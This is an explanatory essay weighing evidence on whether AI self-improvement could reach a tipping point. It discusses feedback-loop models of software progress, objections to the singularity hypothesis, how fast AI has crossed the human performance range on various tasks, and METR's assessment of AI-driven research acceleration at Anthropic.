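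How much this matters depends on how well researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally at first, and only the number of researchers grows.

| Number of researchers | Research effort if they can easily replace experiments | If they can partly replace them | If they can hardly replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the starting level) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
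| 10 times as many | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| A million times as many | 500,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 |

The last column is the harmonic average of researchers and computing power, which can never exceed 2 while computing power is fixed. Self-improvement through software alone would therefore eventually fade, no matter how high r was. In the middle column, research effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

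In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) describe the pace of AI self-improvement as one of the main disagreements among experts. Some expect software advances alone to compress several years of AI progress into one. Others agree that progress would speed up, but think it would not become explosive because new ideas would get harder to find or computing power would run short.

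The evidence doesn't yet favour either side. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow as AI systems do. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, more efficient software lets the same chips run more tests, but if a test has to be almost as large as the newest system, the same chips can run fewer tests as systems grow.

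Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods have improved efficiency much more for large models than for small ones, so small tests may miss some of the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better methods stop helping beyond a level set by the computing power used for training. Software progress would then stop making AI more capable until the company bought more chips.

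A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Asking managers would cost little, but their estimates may be unreliable for a workforce of a million researchers, since none of them has managed one that large.

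The number of chips can also grow. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which help make better AI. This economic loop could in principle accelerate progress even where software improvements alone could not. It would be slower than software improvement, because it depends on raising investment and building factories and power stations.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's paper more broadly attacks what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because growth often speeds up for a time and then levels off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population with a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projections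 Thorstad cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion.

This is a good reason not to extend a hyperbolic curve very far. But the claim Thorstad argues against is much stronger than the claim that human-level AI would be a tipping point. Riley Harris summarized the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter preferred to define a singularity more mildly, as economic growth of more than tenfold in a decade. That means growth of more than about 26 percent a year, and it doesn't require machines to be a thousand times as intelligent as people.

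Another commenter argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something more intelligent than themselves, so machines should have plenty of room to improve beyond human level. There may well be plenty of room, but we can't infer from that how hard each step would be.

Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it. This is probably true, and it is why b is above zero in the model, but r can still be above 1.

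Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows why. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew eighteenfold over the same period, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as chip capacity, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the large fall in research productivity. Progress in chips also required increasingly expensive factories, so this estimate of r can't be applied directly to software.

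In the discussion of Harris's summary, a commenter defending the paper said that Thorstad never meant diminishing returns to be decisive, only to be one reason for doubt that believers should answer with a strong argument. That is reasonable, but it leaves the objection weaker than it looks from the drug figures.

Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of the steps in a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar to cause "growth spurts". Suppose a system spends half its computing time on each of two procedures and AI can improve only one. Even if that procedure comes to take almost no time, the system becomes at most twice as fast and then stops accelerating.

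One of Harris's commenters replied that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by designing methods that need less data when data is scarce. This makes a permanent bottleneck less likely, but it doesn't remove steps that simply take time. Even if those steps prevented an unlimited explosion, research that ran ten times as fast would make a decade of progress in a year, which most people would call a tipping point.

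Thorstad's next objection is that growth faces physical limits. When he wrote, the smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must therefore end eventually, but it need not end soon, and better software doesn't require smaller transistors.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

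This result depends partly on the scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of scale does not affect the strength of the feedback loop. That strength depends on how much a doubling of software efficiency ultimately adds to research effort. Even if a doubling raises an AI system's score by only a few points, those points might double the amount of research the system can do.

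### How strong the loop is now

Let s be the number of doublings in research effort that each doubling of software efficiency produces. In the simple model with fully automated research, s is 1. It is usually lower while people still do much of the work. Improvement keeps accelerating on its own if r × s is above 1, a shorter form of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. From past data, they estimate that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r = 1, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, or roughly 15 percent more effort per point.

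They then estimate how much each point adds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent per point. This makes s about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

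Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only part of research. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 percent per point, which makes the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

But the conclusion depends heavily on r. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed it, so the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues present their result as a rough calculation and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also think each point now adds more to research than it used to. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1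 to GPT-2.

Naam, who is more sceptical, estimated in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". That corresponds to an r × s between 0.1 and 0.2. With r = 1 and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 4.5 points per doubling, each point would add about 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and a 16-point gain would make researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Naam's figure is plausible if r is near 1 and AI helps researchers only modestly, but not if they have really become four times as productive.

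Naam supports his view with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. If a project required twenty such tasks, and success on each was independent, the models would complete the project without help only about 5 percent of the time. Naam also notes that Anthropic reported no cases of AI completing research and development tasks fully autonomously.

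These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet do AI research alone. They are weaker evidence about s, because a researcher who has to step in on one task in seven may still save a lot of time. Naam says he could be wrong, and that people have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

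A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If companies increase their own research effort at a steady rate and AI adds to it, the feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of software by 1/(1 − r × s).

| r × s | How much the feedback multiplies the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no steady rate, because growth keeps speeding up |

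Naam estimates that the feedback makes progress only 11 to 25 percent faster, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would more than double the growth rate. These gains depend on companies continuing to add researchers and chips, and if they stopped, progress would gradually slow.

The table also shows why a tipping point could be hard to see coming. Raising r × s from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly changes the growth rate, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

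### Human-level intelligence or automated AI research?

Acceleration begins when r × s passes 1, whether or not AI has reached human level overall. If researchers and AI can partly replace each other, s is roughly the share of research effort that AI supplies, and how large that share must be before acceleration begins depends on r.

| r | s needed | When acceleration could begin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | When AI supplies about half of the research effort |
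| 1.25 | 0.8 | When AI supplies about four-fifths of it |
| 1 | more than 1 | Only if better software does more than let the same chips run more researchers |
| 0.8 | more than 1.25 | Only if better software also makes each AI researcher considerably better |

An s above 1 is quite possible. Ord points out that models based on efficiency leave out improvements in the AI's intelligence, so they may understate the effect of self-improvement. If its software became twice as efficient, a company might run twice as many AI researchers, or it might use the savings to train a better system and run fewer but more brilliant ones. But if some essential step needs people, that step comes to limit the rest and s falls towards zero, even if AI does 99 percent of the work.

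Automating AI research is therefore much closer to the real threshold than reaching human-level intelligence is, but it doesn't guarantee an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. With r = 0.5 and s = 1, a company could replace every researcher with AI and each doubling would still take twice as long as the last.

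AI research could also be automated long before AI reaches human level. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so they could improve faster and faster while the broad ones did not. The broad abilities would improve faster only if the narrow gains carried over to them, for example if the AI discovered how to learn from much less data.

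AI could just as well reach human level without speeding up self-improvement much. A human-level machine that cost more to run than a researcher's salary would barely change s. If engineers later made it a thousand times cheaper, self-improvement could accelerate without the machine becoming any more intelligent.

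## What happened when AI systems passed human performance

Machines have already passed people at chess, Go, labelling photographs and many other tasks, so we can check two predictions against experience. One is that machines and people will be about equally capable for only a short time. The other is that progress speeds up once machines reach the human level.

### The narrow-range argument

One argument for a short period of parity is that the slowest person's brain is almost identical to the cleverest person's. The range of human intelligence may look wide to humans, but on this argument it must be a very small part of the range of possible minds, so a machine that kept improving would cross it in almost no time.

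Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this argument. She accepts that human brains are very similar, but replies that the cleverest people may be better copies of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which reach a few hundred miles an hour while others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank takes an afternoon to repair because somebody has already designed a fast car, but an inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries behind.

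Harmful mutations could affect people the way the broken fuel tank affects the car. New ones keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so some people always carry more than others. This would produce a wide spread of ability whether the underlying design was easy or hard to improve. Grace says mutations could account for a lot of the spread, but doesn't claim to know how much.

A reader asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. She answered that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange to have a good design and only broken examples of it. Her answer is more convincing for hand-written programs than for neural networks, because developers often get much better results by training a larger network of nearly the same design, or by letting a network run longer on each problem. Machines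 of one design can therefore differ a lot in ability, though the better ones usually cost more to train or run.

### From beginner to champion

Grace's reply shows that the narrow-range argument doesn't work, but its conclusion could still be true. AI Impacts (2020) tested that conclusion by looking up how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the details for chess, its companion page (2020) covers Go, and Korzekwa (2020) covers the computer game StarCraft.

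| Task | Range | Time AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to better than any human | About 21 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Chess programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play. They then took about 50 years to get from a beginner's Elo rating, around 800, to the highest recorded human rating, 2,882, gaining about 42 points a year on average. At that speed, a program would take about nine years to get from 2,500, roughly where grandmasters start, to the human record.

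The *Superintelligence FAQ* used the narrow-range argument, but these figures changed its writer's mind. His later *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* calls Grace's evidence "overall very convincing". It notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo was a fairly big leap in Go, but that Go programs had improved gradually before it.

The photograph test is the exception, but it covers a narrower range of human skill. The gap between an untrained person and one who has practised with the labels is much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion.

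Defenders of the argument can reply that a champion differs from a beginner mainly in years of practice, while the argument was about brains. That is a fair point about raw ability, but employers hire people for what they can do after training. The wider range from beginner to champion therefore matters more for how long people and machines would compete for the same work.

### Nine months on ARC-AGI-2

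Today's general-purpose AI systems can cross the range of human performance on a task much faster than the old game programs did. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60 percent. AI systems scored about 3 percent in May 2025 and above 70 percent in February 2026, so they overtook the average human within nine months.

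Part of this speed comes from measuring in percentages, since scores rise fastest in the middle of the scale, as they did for chess. If the ratio of solved to unsolved puzzles grew at a constant rate over those nine months, it doubled about every six weeks, and the score went from 50 to 70 percent in less than two months.

The designers wanted puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard, so machines were bound to start near zero. The average test-taker is also easier to beat than the best one.

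ARC-AGI-2 is still good evidence that the period of parity can be very short on some tasks, though in chess it lasted for years. But a short period of parity is not itself a tipping point, so to find one we have to look at what happened once AI became useful in AI research.

### Public measures of progress

The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch's later estimate for September 2024 to September 2026 is about 14 points a year.

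The timing doesn't fit a tipping point caused by AI doing AI research. The pace of progress increased in 2024, when AI was doing little of the work of developing AI, and then stayed roughly steady while AI took over more and more of that work. New ways of training models to reason are a more likely cause of the speedup.

A steady rise on this index still means exponential growth in the length of task that AI can do. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to roughly one doubling in METR's "time horizon". At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months.

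METR measures an AI system's time horizon by giving it tasks, mostly in software, and timing skilled people on the same kind of work. The 50 percent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes in half of its attempts. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published in The Decoder, reported in December 2025 that the model had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, so a system may be dependable only on tasks much shorter than the longest ones it can sometimes complete.

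METR's figures from January 2026 do show an acceleration. The 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. More recent values can't show whether this has continued, because METR has too few long tasks. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Once a system solves nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how much it has improved.

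Performance on real research looks less impressive. By Epoch's rule of thumb, Naam would expect OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. But on OpenAI's own research tasks, its models reached 80 percent only for work of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July 2026 than their average for the year so far. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also give better models harder work, so a flat success rate could hide some improvement. His comparison is good evidence that tests overstate what AI can do alone in a laboratory, but weaker evidence that AI has stopped becoming more useful there.

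### Who does the work at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of AI's part in AI research, describes how the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write whole files. By May 2026, according to the company, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs.

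In September Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As the Los Angeles Times explained in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction, with people still supervising. Anthropic supplied the data, set this standard and used its own models to judge which tasks met it.

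These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If someone used to write a piece of code in an hour and now spends 50 minutes checking what Claude wrote, Claude has written all the code but saved only ten minutes.

### Narayanan's case against a phase change

Narayanan made a broader version of this point in September 2026, in response to Anthropic's chart. He argued that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process. Even automating the whole process would not guarantee faster progress, and faster progress might not lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

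Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point, but they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. As Claude leads more of Anthropic's research, Narayanan expects the same pattern and predicts that "it won't be a phase change".

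He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere consult similar models and end up with similar ideas. Even if AI did every task that people could specify, people would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to describe.

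Anthropic interprets the same trend differently, saying it has "huge implications" and that AI able to build itself would be a major event in the history of technology. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Neither company claims that its AI can already improve itself without people, so they disagree with Narayanan mainly about what happens next.

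Narayanan is right that each of his steps could fail. But software engineering is an imperfect precedent, because a software company has to find out what its customers want, while AI researchers have many tests they can use to check quickly whether a new method works. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July 2026, Narayanan says his view of AI as a normal technology holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

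### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic did not think it had crossed its own warning threshold for automated research. A larger threshold in its safety policy requires progress to be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this condition.

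Days later, METR published the first detailed outside study of the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

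They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80 percent, but thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate varies a good deal with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights the widest range and the effect of including other companies.

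| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

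The unreleased models help explain why METR found an acceleration that Epoch's public index doesn't show. Epoch also tracks the best model from any company, so one company could speed up without changing the overall trend much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one step up with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

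METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress within a year, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

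The biggest weakness is secrecy. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

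Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the whole exercise, noting METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's hope of a $1.4 trillion valuation. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic gains if investors believe its progress is speeding up. But METR accused Anthropic of understating the acceleration in the company's August risk report, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to do that. In a separate review of that report (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

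Other sceptics accept that Anthropic is moving faster but question how much of the acceleration is due to AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but companies also use a great deal of computing power for experiments and for running AI agents. If more chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration, AI contributed less to it.

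### What a doubled pace would imply

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which is 3 times as much as before. If software used to contribute two units out of three, it has to contribute five out of six, which is 2.5 times as much. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

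If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress and only labour becomes more productive, the gain in labour productivity has to be the square of the gain in software progress. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster would therefore require labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to be about 10 times as productive.

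That is close to the employees' figure of 12, but far above the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's earlier survey. Either Anthropic's internal models are much more useful than the ones those workers had, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Even a gain this large would not show that the process sustains itself. In the simple feedback model, software growth 2.5 to 3 times as fast means r × s is between 0.60 and 0.67, below the threshold of 1. That would be higher than Naam's estimate and slightly higher than the highest estimate that can be drawn from Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

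One year of data is not enough to tell whether the new pace will last. If the pace is still rising, the loop could be stronger than these figures suggest. If a new set of tools gave researchers a single large boost, progress could slow again as ideas get harder to find. Cotra takes the first possibility seriously and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is still in dispute.

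If AI has doubled the pace and the increase lasts, this would still be a tipping point in a modest sense, and it would have happened before AI reached human level. Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and according to McCandlish, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. Walsh thought a tipping point below human level unlikely, so METR's finding, if it holds up, counts against his view. It would also contradict one step in Narayanan's argument, because automating tasks would have sped up progress at one company, at least on tasks with clear answers, though his doubts about the later steps would remain.

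### Steady progress before a threshold

Some sceptics go further and treat smooth progress as evidence that no threshold exists. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejects the reply that AI has not reached the threshold yet. He argues that performance has improved smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, with "no phase transition, no inflection point".

But the scaling law he relies on describes how much AI improves with a given amount of computing power. It doesn't describe how fast researchers find better methods, which is where self-improvement would first appear. A more basic problem is that he calculated the line on his graph from the growth of computing power and a scaling law instead of plotting test results, so the line would have been smooth however AI systems had performed.

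El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so a system that already answers 90 percent of the questions correctly can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves.

Steady progress should lower someone's belief in a threshold more if AI has already passed more of the levels where the threshold could plausibly be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to be anywhere between no automation of AI research and complete automation.

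| Part of the range AI has passed without a self-sustaining acceleration | Chance of seeing this if a threshold exists | Belief in a threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

Steady progress is therefore weak evidence against a tipping point at first and becomes strong only near the end of the range. Its strength also depends on the proposed threshold. Anyone who expected a runaway once AI wrote most of a company's code should now have serious doubts, because Anthropic passed that point months ago and no runaway followed. Someone who expects a runaway only once AI can choose research directions and carry out the work alone has learned much less. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda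 or designs its own successor.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how far along the range AI is. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies don't systematically report what share of their research is automated, or how much of their models' improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. El Louadi published his argument on 30 November 2025, a month into the period for which METR later measured a faster pace at Anthropic. One month of data could not have shown the change, and METR's estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic still hasn't released.
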